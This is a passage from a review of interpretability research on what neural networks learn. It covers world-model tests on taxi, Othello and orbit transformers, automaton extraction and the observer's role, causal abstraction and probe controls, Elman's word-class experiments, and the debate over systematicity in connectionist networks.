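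When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691, and the share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Compression was still far from 1, so a weak signal may not be the whole explanation.

Both groups' results can be right. Two contexts aren't equivalent for the network if it allows different continuations after them, even if a decoder reliably gives them the same label. The failed pairs therefore show that the network's later behaviour depends on the route the taxi took, but not that the network has the wrong streets. Vafa and colleagues concluded more about the streets than their tests could support.

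This defence doesn't apply to the other two networks. The same averaging method reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17.1% in the one with traffic. But a trained probe reached 92.3% accuracy on the shortest-route network, so information about the position is present there in some form. A low compression score can therefore have different causes in different networks, and we can't identify the cause from the score alone.

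Changes to the training objective have had mixed effects. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression when networks trained on shortest routes learn to predict several turns at once. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, networks trained on the random walks learned to predict their own next internal vector as well as the next turn. The reconstructed map was visibly closer to the real one, although all the networks in the comparison scored 100% on next-step legality. Beckmann and colleagues compared this kind of network with an ordinary one of the same size and found only slightly better compression (0.556 against 0.523).

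### What a network extrapolates to new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested networks by training them further on small new tasks. For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 labelled examples, and examined its predictions for other move sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network extrapolates from the true states, two sequences that lead to the same board should always get the same prediction, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones. They scored each property from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1.

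They used the same method for a walker on a line of five positions. All the networks had learned to predict only legal moves, but the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer's first choice was legal 99.9% of the time, and it scored 0.70 and 0.62.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group states by their legal next moves. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 at separating different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at separating boards with different legal moves. All five architectures showed this kind of gap in both games. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal moves had similar vectors. But that network could still tell the individual intersections apart, so similar vectors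 don't necessarily mean that a network has lost the distinction between states. With only 100 examples to learn from, a network may give similar vectors the same label even if it could separate them with more training.

The results for untrained networks also make the Othello scores hard to interpret. A transformer with random initial weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, no worse than the trained one on the first score and better on the second. Yet training on Othello had clearly given the trained transformer useful information about the board. When both networks learned to report which player had more tiles, the trained one reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%.

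Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores adapt better to new tasks. They report correlations of up to 0.97 but omit the signs. For accuracy on a task about the edge squares, they report 0.96, but the published scores give −0.96, largely because one untrained network had an extreme score and adapted worst. These correlations therefore can't support the claim.

### Planetary orbits

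The best-known experiment in the 2025 paper asks whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The correct formula is

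F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, and r is the distance between them. The search found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even include the distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct formula every time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the network couldn't have worked out the mass from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from every test orbit in the training data, which left only the distance to account for. In another test, with two bodies of similar mass, the formula was still wrong.

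*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the input format. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring positions. The best straight-line fit from the network's vectors for these symbols to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. The network must have had more accurate positions in some other form to predict so well, but the distance would have been hard to extract for a new task.

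Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on simpler orbits with ordinary numbers as inputs. A network that saw only the last two positions represented the force with an R² of about 0.999. One that saw up to 100 positions represented the force less well, with an R² of about 0.9, but it represented the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and made more accurate long-range predictions. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses.

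The evidence came only from linear probes, so it didn't establish that either network uses these quantities to predict. The two descriptions also contain much the same information. All the orbits had the same central mass, so a planet's ellipse, position and direction of travel determine its velocity, and its position and velocity determine its ellipse. Both networks could therefore distinguish exactly the same states of the planet and differ only in which quantities are easy to read from their internal states.

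## How can the network's own structure be told from the observer's?

Most of the structure described so far depends partly on the analyst's choices, such as the regions of a partition, the threshold in the taxi tests, or the quantities probed for in the orbit networks. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, argued that such choices can even determine what class of machine an observer needs to describe a system.

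### The observers' paradox

Their example is a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes r if it is in the right half of the circle and l if it is in the left. A run of r's followed by a run of l's counts as a sentence. If the wheel turns 50 degrees between checks, the dot stays in each half for three or four checks, and the only sentences are rrrllll, rrrrlll and rrrrllll. A slower wheel produces longer sentences. At any fixed speed there are at most three different sentences, and the numbers of r's and l's in each differ by at most one.

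Kolen and Pollack then pool the sentences of many wheels with different speeds into one language. No finite automaton can recognise it, because the number of l's must match the number of r's to within one, and the number of r's has no upper limit. A machine with a stack can recognise it, so the language is context-free. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, r, c and l, each wheel has up to seven sentences, with three runs of nearly equal length. A single stack can't compare three runs, so the language becomes context-sensitive and requires a more powerful machine. The proof they sketch doesn't quite work, since a union of context-sensitive languages can belong to a simpler class, but the result is correct. The observer can also make the language context-sensitive with only two regions, by letting each sentence continue through a second run of r's.

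The wheels are the same in every case. Kolen and Pollack call this the observers' paradox and conclude that computational complexity can't be an objective property of a physical system. Kolen applied this conclusion and his argument from sensitivity to initial conditions to recurrent networks. He wrote that a dynamical system is equivalent to a finite automaton only given the researcher's bias.

The argument shows much less about any single wheel. One wheel has at most three sentences, or seven with three regions. A finite automaton can recognise any finite list of sentences, so each wheel needs nothing more powerful under either way of observing it. The unlimited matching appears only when Kolen and Pollack pool the wheels. They compare this to inferring English from its individual speakers, but a single wheel, unlike an English speaker, can't produce sentences of many lengths.

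They also describe a single system whose speed changes slowly and chaotically. Its runs reached several hundred symbols, and a plot of the count of l's against the count of r's followed a diagonal. With three regions, all three counts rose together. This example meets the objection only if the speed can come arbitrarily close to zero. If the wheel has a minimum speed above zero, its runs have a maximum length, and a finite automaton with enough states can recognise all its sentences.

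A wheel also differs from a language network because it has no inputs or outputs of its own, and the r's and l's are the observer's measurements. A network that classifies strings receives symbols and produces answers, and no partition of its hidden states can change which strings it accepts. When a grid with two intervals gave an automaton that rejected every string, we could tell that the automaton was wrong because the network accepted 11. The paradox still applies to some extent when the analyst must decide how to read the outputs. For example, the threshold in the taxi tests strongly affected the compression scores.

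Kolen and Pollack consider the reply that the wheel's speed and angle together act as a stack. They reject it because a stack can push and pop arbitrary symbols, and a wheel can't. That is a good reason, but it rests on what the wheel would do, which is the same for every observer. So at least one computational property of the wheel is objective.

### Can a rock implement any automaton?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam took the worry further in *Representation and Reality* (1988), arguing that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and replies to it.

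Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock passes through seven sets of exact physical states, s₁ to s₇, one for each minute. Outside influences such as radiation keep changing the rock, so it never returns to exactly the same state, and the sets don't overlap. To match the rock to an automaton that alternates between states A and B, Putnam defines the rock's state a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and its state b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs.

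If a network's trajectory contains 100 different hidden states, an analyst can fit any sequence of 100 automaton states to it by assigning the hidden states to regions afterwards.

Chalmers replies that an implementation has to satisfy what he calls strong conditionals. If the rock were in state a, however it got there, it would have to go to b. It did so on this occasion, but slightly different weather might have sent it somewhere else. The rock also has to make the right transitions from states of the automaton that didn't come up. If the automaton takes inputs, the rock needs a correct transition for every pair of state and input, including inputs that didn't occur. Putnam's rock reproduces only a trace, the states that the automaton goes through in one run.

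If Chalmers is right, a recorded trajectory is poor evidence that a network implements an automaton, however well the automaton fits it. The evidence has to come from how the network would change state under different inputs. An analyst can collect it by first fixing the regions that stand for the automaton's states, then restoring saved hidden states and giving the network inputs it didn't receive in them. If a wrong division into two regions has an even chance of predicting each new transition, it will pass 20 independent tests only about once in a million attempts.

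Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton. Chalmers could accept this, but he and Bishop disagree about whether a trace could be enough for a mind. A trace clearly isn't enough to determine what a network has learned, since that includes how it would respond to sentences it hasn't received.

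### Systems that record their inputs

Chalmers shows that strong conditionals don't rule out every unwanted mapping. Any system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is put implements every automaton that has no inputs. If the automaton has inputs, the system needs a record of everything it has received, which Chalmers calls an input memory. With that and a dial, it implements every automaton that would give the same outputs to the same inputs. If such a system always outputs 0, it would count as implementing a program that tests whether each number is prime and outputs 0 either way.

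The toy network from automaton extraction has almost exactly this kind of memory. Its rule was hₜ = (hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)/2, and it answered "yes" to strings that end in 11. In binary, each step inserts the new digit right after the point and shifts the others one place to the right. The string 110 gives 0.011, and adding a 1 to the end of the string gives 0.1011. The value of h records every digit except zeros at the start of the string.

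A hidden state can be labelled Odd if its binary digits include an odd number of 1s, and Even otherwise. In every state the network can reach, an input of 1 switches the label and an input of 0 keeps it. The network therefore has all the transitions of the odd-even automaton, including those for inputs it did not receive. Yet its answers have nothing to do with odd and even. On Chalmers's definition, it implements an automaton with six states, which pairs each of the three states needed to detect 11 with Odd and with Even.

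If we merge equivalent states, the six become three and the odd-even distinction disappears. Minimisation therefore partly guards against structure that the observer has added, but it also hides differences in method. For example, the language models that tracked permutations in two different ways would have the same minimal automaton.

Chalmers prefers to define each state as a list of components. In his combinatorial state automata, each component occupies its own region of the physical system, and the system must make the right transition from every combination of components. A plain record of inputs fails this test, because recombining parts of two different records gives the wrong results. A false implementation with three components could pass only by copying the entire state into each component at every step, which would triple its size each time and make it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger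 after 100 steps.

Neural networks rarely have such separate regions, since many units help encode each distinction. Researchers therefore change the coordinates of the hidden state before looking for the components, as Elman did with principal component analysis. How much freedom they should have in choosing the coordinates is an important question.

### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

Causal abstraction is a common way to test whether a network carries out an algorithm. The analyst chooses a reversible function, the alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assigns some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. The analyst then runs the network on two inputs, copies the variable's coordinates from one run into the other, converts the result back into activations, and completes the run. This intervention succeeds if the network's output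 matches what the algorithm would output after the same change to its variable. The intervention accuracy is the share of interventions that succeed.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
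2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network's layers can accommodate the steps of the algorithm in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Because no two inputs produce the same activations, every layer contains a complete record of the input, like Chalmers's input memory. A complex enough map can use this record to compute what the algorithm would answer after any exchange, then choose activations that make the network give that answer. The map therefore performs the computation that the analyst attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe the proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

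The theorem doesn't apply to a network that brings different histories to exactly the same point. The two-unit odd-even network, for example, is at (0, 0) after both 0 and 00. But Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer at initialisation almost surely has different activations for every input, if we ignore rounding.

A perfect map might exist and still be impossible to find, so they also trained maps on real networks. In the first task, the network receives four groups of numbers and has to determine whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. A small three-layer network solved this almost perfectly. With linear maps, the variables of two plausible algorithms were easy to exchange in the early layers but much harder in the third. With non-linear maps, intervention accuracy was close to its maximum in every layer. An analyst who had used only linear maps might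 have concluded that the network computes these variables in its early layers. The most complex map also reached more than 80% intervention accuracy on a network with random weights.

One algorithm, which begins by copying the first group of numbers, was harder to map and stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for it.

The second task used Pythia language models of four sizes. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm first determines whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with all four, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were still random. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began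 to answer correctly after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. The theorem doesn't cover models that don't solve the task, such as those with random weights.

High intervention accuracy can therefore come entirely from the map. But when the training and test sentences shared no names, the map that had worked well before had low accuracy on the test sentences. A map that reflects the network's own structure should also work on new names, so testing it on new kinds of input is a useful safeguard.

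### Limiting the map and comparing with random labels

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map approached perfect accuracy only after full training, and it followed the model's performance much more closely than the non-linear maps did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned some of the task. And if a network encodes a variable non-linearly, a linear map will miss it.

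Researchers met the same problem earlier with probes, which can learn a task instead of revealing what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In a control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label from the same set as the real labels and keeps that label wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

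They tested probes that identify parts of speech, with 45 possible labels, from the first layer of ELMo, a language model based on LSTMs:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes scored almost the same on the real task, but the large non-linear one learned random labels nearly as well as real ones. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, this probe did slightly better with random rules than with the real ones (93.0% against 92.3%). Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by switching off random units during training, didn't reliably help.

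Selectivity also depends on the network. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with both the real task and the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, which confirms that it doesn't depend on the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because random labels are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

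Random word labels are the wrong comparison for hidden states that depend on a whole sequence, so *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives each sequence the state labels of another sequence. On odd-even strings, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. A probe can also score well by detecting only how far along the sequence a state is, so *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. Its probes separate hidden states that lead to success from those that lead to failure. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they beat the shuffled controls by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

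*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property. That seems right, but a network can encode a property without using it. In the toy network, a probe that counted the 1s in the binary form of h would always tell Odd from Even and would do no better than chance on shuffled labels, although the network never uses the distinction.

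### Changing part of a hidden state

We can tell the network's own structure from the observer's by intervening on the network's state. If we change the toy network's state from 0.75 to 0.875 (0.11 to 0.111 in binary), the label changes from Even to Odd. But the first two digits stay the same, and the third can never move into the first two places, so no later answer changes, whatever the input. If we change the state from 0.75 to 0.25, the current answer changes from "yes" to "no", and if the next input is 1, the next answer will now be "no" as well.

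In a recurrent network, an informative intervention changes only the part of the hidden state that supposedly carries the automaton's state. All later transitions should then follow the new automaton state, for every continuation the experimenter can try. If the old and new automaton states are equivalent, the network's later behavior should not change. Copying the whole hidden state from one run into another proves nothing about the automaton. The network's future depends only on that state and the inputs, so it has to continue as it would have in the first run.

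In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) ran a limited version of this test on an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. The model has to choose the right verb form in sentences that have at least three words between subject and verb, such as "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". Their probes predicted from the internal activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. On the upper layer's hidden state, the probe was right 90% of the time when the model went on to choose the correct form, and 62% of the time when it didn't.

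Probes trained right after the subject worked badly on the words that followed, while those trained on the words between the subject and the verb worked for most of that stretch. The model therefore seems to encode the subject's number in one form at the subject and in another afterwards. Someone who used only the first kind of probe might have concluded that the model forgets the number and recovers it at the verb.

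Giulianelli and colleagues intervened by pausing the model after the subject, comparing the probe's prediction with the correct grammatical number, and adjusting the activations slightly to reduce the probe's error. The model then processed the rest of the sentence without further changes to its activations.

| Sentences | Correct verb without intervention | Correct verb with intervention |
|---|---|---|
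| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense versions with the same structure | 70.7% | 75.6% |

In the example above, the model had scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". After the intervention it scored "suggests" higher, while its scores for the words in between hardly changed. The effect lasted until the verb and also reached the LSTM's gates, which the researchers had not changed directly. So the model uses at least some of the information that the probe reads. But the intervention corrected only a third of the errors in the original sentences and a sixth in the nonsense versions. The experiment also didn't compare the intervention with equally large changes in random directions. Such comparisons matter because in Levinson's search for belief states, a random group of features scored almost as high as the chosen one.

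### Othello-GPT

The best-known interventions on a transformer's states use a network that predicts moves in Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves without giving it the rules or any description of the board. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. The network has eight layers with 512 dimensions, and each of the 60 possible moves is one symbol. Later researchers mostly study the version trained on synthetic games, in which every legal move was equally likely.

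Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. Non-linear probes worked better than linear ones, which suggested that the network encodes the board non-linearly. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probes would output a different board. In some cases, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a simpler, linear probe is enough for the same network if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the accuracy of such probes rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the sixth.

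These labels suit the network better because of the game's rules. A move is legal if it encloses the opponent's discs, whichever colour they are, so a network that predicts legal moves needs to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. To turn "mine" into a colour, a probe also needs information about whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. No linear probe can compute this combination from the two facts separately, so the need for a non-linear probe came from the observers' choice of labels. With the new labels, researchers could also change the network's moves just by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting one.

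In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the comparison to seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the board features were very similar across models. The matching used no labelled examples, so a trained probe can't have supplied the board. But the results show only what an observer can recover, not what the models use to choose moves.

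The synthetic-game network also did very well on Vafa and colleagues' compression test, which compares the network's predictions and doesn't use probes. Linear probes, interventions and the compression test all point to the same board states. That agreement is better evidence than any one of the three, because each depends on different choices by the analyst.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

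After an intervention, researchers usually check only the next few outputs, but a state is defined by all its possible futures. When Beckmann and colleagues replaced the taxi's position, they checked a single move next to the goal. That check couldn't have revealed the mistakes the same network made when the destination was far away.

The changed activations may also be unlike any that the network produces by itself. Each half of an exchange comes from a real input, but there might be no input that produces the combination. The network's response then shows how it behaves in an unusual state, which may differ from how it works in normal use.

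Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that many algorithms can align with one network. Testing every exchange whose result one algorithm predicts doesn't rule out another algorithm that makes the same predictions.

Failed interventions are also hard to interpret. Suppose two hidden units are both 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the verb depends on the sign of their sum. If an experimenter sets the first unit to zero, the sum keeps its sign and the verb stays correct, even though the network normally uses both units. The full title of *Refit the Probe* states that removing a single direction does not test necessity. An experimenter should train a new probe after the removal to see whether the information is still there.

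Even if an intervention changed every later verb as predicted, it would not show exactly what the state represents. The state might represent the grammatical subject, or only whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Both possibilities predict the same verbs, so an experimenter can distinguish them only with sentences or tasks where they predict different outputs.

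## What would make the learned structure syntactic rather than task-specific?

A network can learn grammatical categories such as noun and verb by predicting words, so it isn't obvious whether these categories are syntax or only something the task rewarded. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) described a recurrent network whose hidden states grouped words into nouns and verbs, and nouns into animate and inanimate, although nothing in its input marked these classes.

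### Elman's word-class experiment

A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate" and "cat move", from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. It filled in templates like "human noun, verb of eating, food noun". (The paper's tables list 12 word categories and 16 templates, although the text gives 13 and 15.) The sentences formed a single stream of 27,354 words without breaks between them. The network had 150 hidden units and went through this stream six times, learning to predict the next word.

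The network's error on the actual next words was 0.88, hardly better than the 1.0 it would have got with all its output units off. The error was only 0.053, and the mean cosine 0.916, when its outputs were compared with the probabilities of the possible next words, a measure Elman also used in 1991.

He then froze the weights, saved the hidden state after every word, and averaged the states for each of the 29 words over all its contexts. A cluster tree of the averages had one main branch for verbs and one for nouns. The verbs divided into those that always, sometimes or never take an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns divided into humans and animals, and the animals into large ones (lion, dragon, monster) and small ones (cat, mouse, dog). The inanimate nouns included separate branches for food and breakable things.

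The templates account for all of this apparent mixture of syntax and meaning. Only human nouns come before "think" and "sleep", and food nouns only follow "eat". The stream never contains "rock think" or "smash think". An English speaker would find the first odd but grammatical and the second ungrammatical, but word prediction alone gives a network no basis for treating them as different kinds of mistake. Elman acknowledges that the network has no information about what its categories mean, and repeats Jay McClelland's comparison with trying to learn a language by listening to the radio.

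Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging each word's hidden states might have produced the clusters by itself. A hidden state depends heavily on the words before it, and words of the same category tend to follow the same kinds of words, so their average states could be similar even in an untrained network. Elman responded by clustering all the individual states. He reports the same tree, with extra branches for each word's separate occurrences and no occurrence in another word's branch. However, the hidden states of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues' network clustered by letter even before training, so a tree for Elman's network with its initial weights would have been a better control.

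In a further test, Elman replaced "man" throughout with a new word, "zog", and ran the trained network on the new sentences without further training. The average hidden state for "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. The network had never received the input pattern for "zog", so it can't have learned anything about the word. Its position among the human nouns must have come from the hidden states before it, which already encoded an expectation of such a noun. Elman doesn't report whether the network predicted suitable verbs after "zog", which would have shown whether it could also use the category.

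The states after "boy" formed separate groups for the beginning and the end of a sentence, and so did the states after "girl". These groups could mark subject and object, but they could just as well mark position, because in sentences this short the subject always comes first and the object third.

### Three meanings of "syntactic"

In 1991 Elman wrote that this experiment's relevance to grammatical structure "is unclear" because all the sentences had the same basic structure, and he built his next artificial language with relative clauses. In the same paper he described the hidden units as a memory that is "very task-specific". People use "syntactic" for at least three different properties, and whether his description counts against the learned structure being syntactic depends on which one we mean.

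A network's states can be syntactic by tracking grammatical categories, such as noun, and grammatical relations, such as subject. Elman illustrates the difference with "The boy broke the window", "The rock broke the window" and "The window broke". "Boy", "rock" and "window" are nouns wherever they appear, but "window" is the subject only in the last sentence. To track subjects, a network has to combine the word with its place in the sentence. The three subjects also play different parts in the event, since the boy does the breaking, the rock is what he might have used, and the window is what breaks. A state that tracks who did what represents meaning rather than syntax, even though the two often go together.

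In a stricter sense, "syntactic" describes how the network processes its states. A state is syntactic in this sense only if it has parts, or the network at least has a shared mechanism, that lets the network treat all states of the same form alike, whatever their content. A network that stored a separate response to each of a thousand sentences could track their subjects perfectly without meeting this condition.

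Finally, "syntactic" may mean that the structure serves more than one task. People use what they know about subjects and objects to understand sentences, produce them and judge whether they are grammatical. By this standard, a network's states are task-specific if they are useful only for predicting the next word.

### Do the states have parts?

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a theory of the mind needs structure in the stricter sense. In the classical systems they defend, complex representations contain simpler ones, and the content of the whole depends on the content of the parts and their arrangement. Processes in these systems respond to the form of a representation. For example, a machine might write P on a tape whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there. Given "A and B", it writes "A", and the same rule works when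 P and Q are themselves long expressions.

They contrast this with a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The label "A and B" contains the label "A", but the first node doesn't contain the second, and the network would behave the same with different labels. Similarly, an analyst may label a hidden state "plural subject inside a relative clause", but the state need not have parts that correspond to the parts of the label.

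Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a representation has constituents only if its parts are themselves representations. The many activation values in a hidden state don't necessarily meet this condition. For example, a pattern across 70 units could stand for "plural subject" as a whole, with no smaller pattern in it that stands for "plural".

Their best-known argument concerns systematicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the standard example: nobody who knows English can understand "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if people represent both sentences with the same three parts. But a network could learn to handle one sentence but not the other.

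The philosopher Tim van Gelder replied in 1990 that there are two ways to combine parts. In what he called concatenative compositionality, the whole contains its parts, as the written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John". In functional compositionality, there are reliable ways to build the whole from its parts and to recover them from it, but the parts need not be present in the whole. Elman described the open state of his combination lock as compositional in the functional sense.

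Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, adds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument would also apply to networks that implement classical machines. They accept that such networks are possible, and these networks clearly can have representations with parts. He traces the mistake to their assumption that each concept is tied to its own node or group of nodes. In Elman's networks, "John" affects the hidden state differently in "John hit Mary" and in "Mary hit John", so the same units can record who hit whom. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* claims that the argument can be defended against critics like Chalmers but fails for another reason.

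### Can a network use structure without taking it apart?

A network that stores structure may still be unable to use it. Fodor and McLaughlin argued in 1990 that a process can respond to the structure of a representation only if the representation's parts are explicitly present. Chalmers tested this with sentences like "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John". He used five words for each of the three roles, giving 125 active and 125 passive sentences.

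The first of his two networks compressed each sentence into 13 numbers. It learned to compress three items of 13 numbers each into one set of 13 and to reconstruct the original three from it. To encode a phrase within a sentence, the network compressed the phrase first and used the result as one of the three items. The second network learned to convert the 13 numbers for an active sentence directly into the 13 for its passive version. After training on 75 pairs, it converted all 50 remaining active sentences correctly, and it did equally well from passive to active.

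Chalmers concludes that the network responds to syntactic structure without first extracting the parts. A table of memorised pairs couldn't have converted the new sentences, so the network must have learned something general. The test was fairly easy, though. With 75 of the 125 combinations in training, each word had appeared in each role about 15 times. The first network had also learned to encode all 250 sentences, including the test sentences. A later paper, *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, reports that this network generalised much less well when trained on only a sample of the sentences, and attributes this to how Chalmers coded the words.

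Correct conversions also can't rule out that the second network separates the subject, verb and object inside its own hidden layer. If it does, the parts are present, but in different directions of state space rather than in different places.

Fodor and McLaughlin had another objection, which no single successful network can answer. They took it to be a law that minds are systematic, so a theory has to explain why they must be. Showing that a network can be systematic isn't enough, because someone could wire up a similar one that treats "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" as unrelated. Chalmers replies that a slightly rewired brain might not be systematic either, and that what matters is whether systematicity would develop under different conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a programmer can also write classical rules that accept one of the two sentences and not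 the other, so a classical architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity either.

An experimenter can at least check Chalmers's condition for trained networks by training many copies with different initial weights and different samples of sentences, and seeing how often the same structure appears. The wider dispute remained unsettled in 1994, when *On being systematically connectionist* noted that it was generally unclear whether the networks proposed until then really answered Fodor and Pylyshyn.

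### Shared causes and clusters

Martin Davies proposed a condition in 1991 based on causes rather than parts. A system is causally systematic with respect to a pattern if the transitions that fit the pattern have a common cause inside the system. In Elman's 1991 language, for example, a plural verb can follow any of the four plural nouns, "boys", "girls", "cats" and "dogs". A network might have learned this separately for each noun, or all four nouns might shift the hidden state in the same direction, and that shift might raise the scores of all the plural verbs.

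The two networks could make identical predictions, but damage would affect them differently. An experimenter could destroy agreement for "boys" in the first network and leave it intact for "dogs", whereas removing the shared direction in the second would destroy agreement for both.

Davies's condition suits hidden states better than a search for parts does, because an analyst doesn't have to find a part of the state that stands for "plural". But a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step for every word, so in one sense all its transitions have the common cause that the condition requires. A more useful test is whether one feature of the hidden state, such as a position along some direction, has the same effect whichever word produced it.

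We also need to know which features of the state carry content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Shea argued in 2007 that content belongs to the regions where activation patterns cluster and to the relations between those regions, rather than to individual units or exact patterns. The advantages of this view are that researchers can compare clusters in networks with different numbers of units and that the clusters can play a causal part in processing.

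Shea's proposal fits Elman's tree of nouns and verbs well, but it is harder to apply to the counting networks, where every distance from the fixed point mattered, or to networks that had several clusters for one state of the grammar.

### Prediction rewards grammar

A learned structure can be both syntactic and task-specific. When the task is to predict words, training rewards a network for tracking every grammatical fact that affects which words can come next. A state that tracks the number of the main subject, for example, is syntactic because it tracks a grammatical relation, and task-specific because the task rewarded it.

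We also can't conclude that structure is syntactic just because the task did not reward it. For example, the fifteen-unit network kept traces of the path even though it did not need them, and those traces are not part of the Reber grammar's current state.

A third case is a grammatical fact that makes no difference to later words. On component 2 of Elman's 1991 network, the states for singular and plural subjects converged after the main verb, although a syntactic tree of "boys hear boys" would still mark the subject as plural. Nothing later in Elman's language depends on the subject's number, so even a machine that follows the grammar perfectly could merge the two states. The convergence therefore does not show that the network tracked only the coming verb form and never the subject.

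Unlike Elman's training language, English has sentences like "The boys hear themselves". If Elman had included words like "themselves", training would have rewarded the network for keeping the subject's number after the verb. How long the network keeps a grammatical fact may therefore reflect the language in its training data more than any lack of syntax.

### Two grammars for the same sentences

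Even perfect knowledge of which words can follow which doesn't settle how the words group into phrases. Take the part of Elman's language in which all the nouns and verbs are singular, every verb has an object, and relative clauses come only at the end. Here are two grammars for it, where N stands for any noun and V for any verb:

| Grammar A | Grammar B |
|---|---|
| S → N V NP | S → N V N |
| NP → N | S → S who V N |
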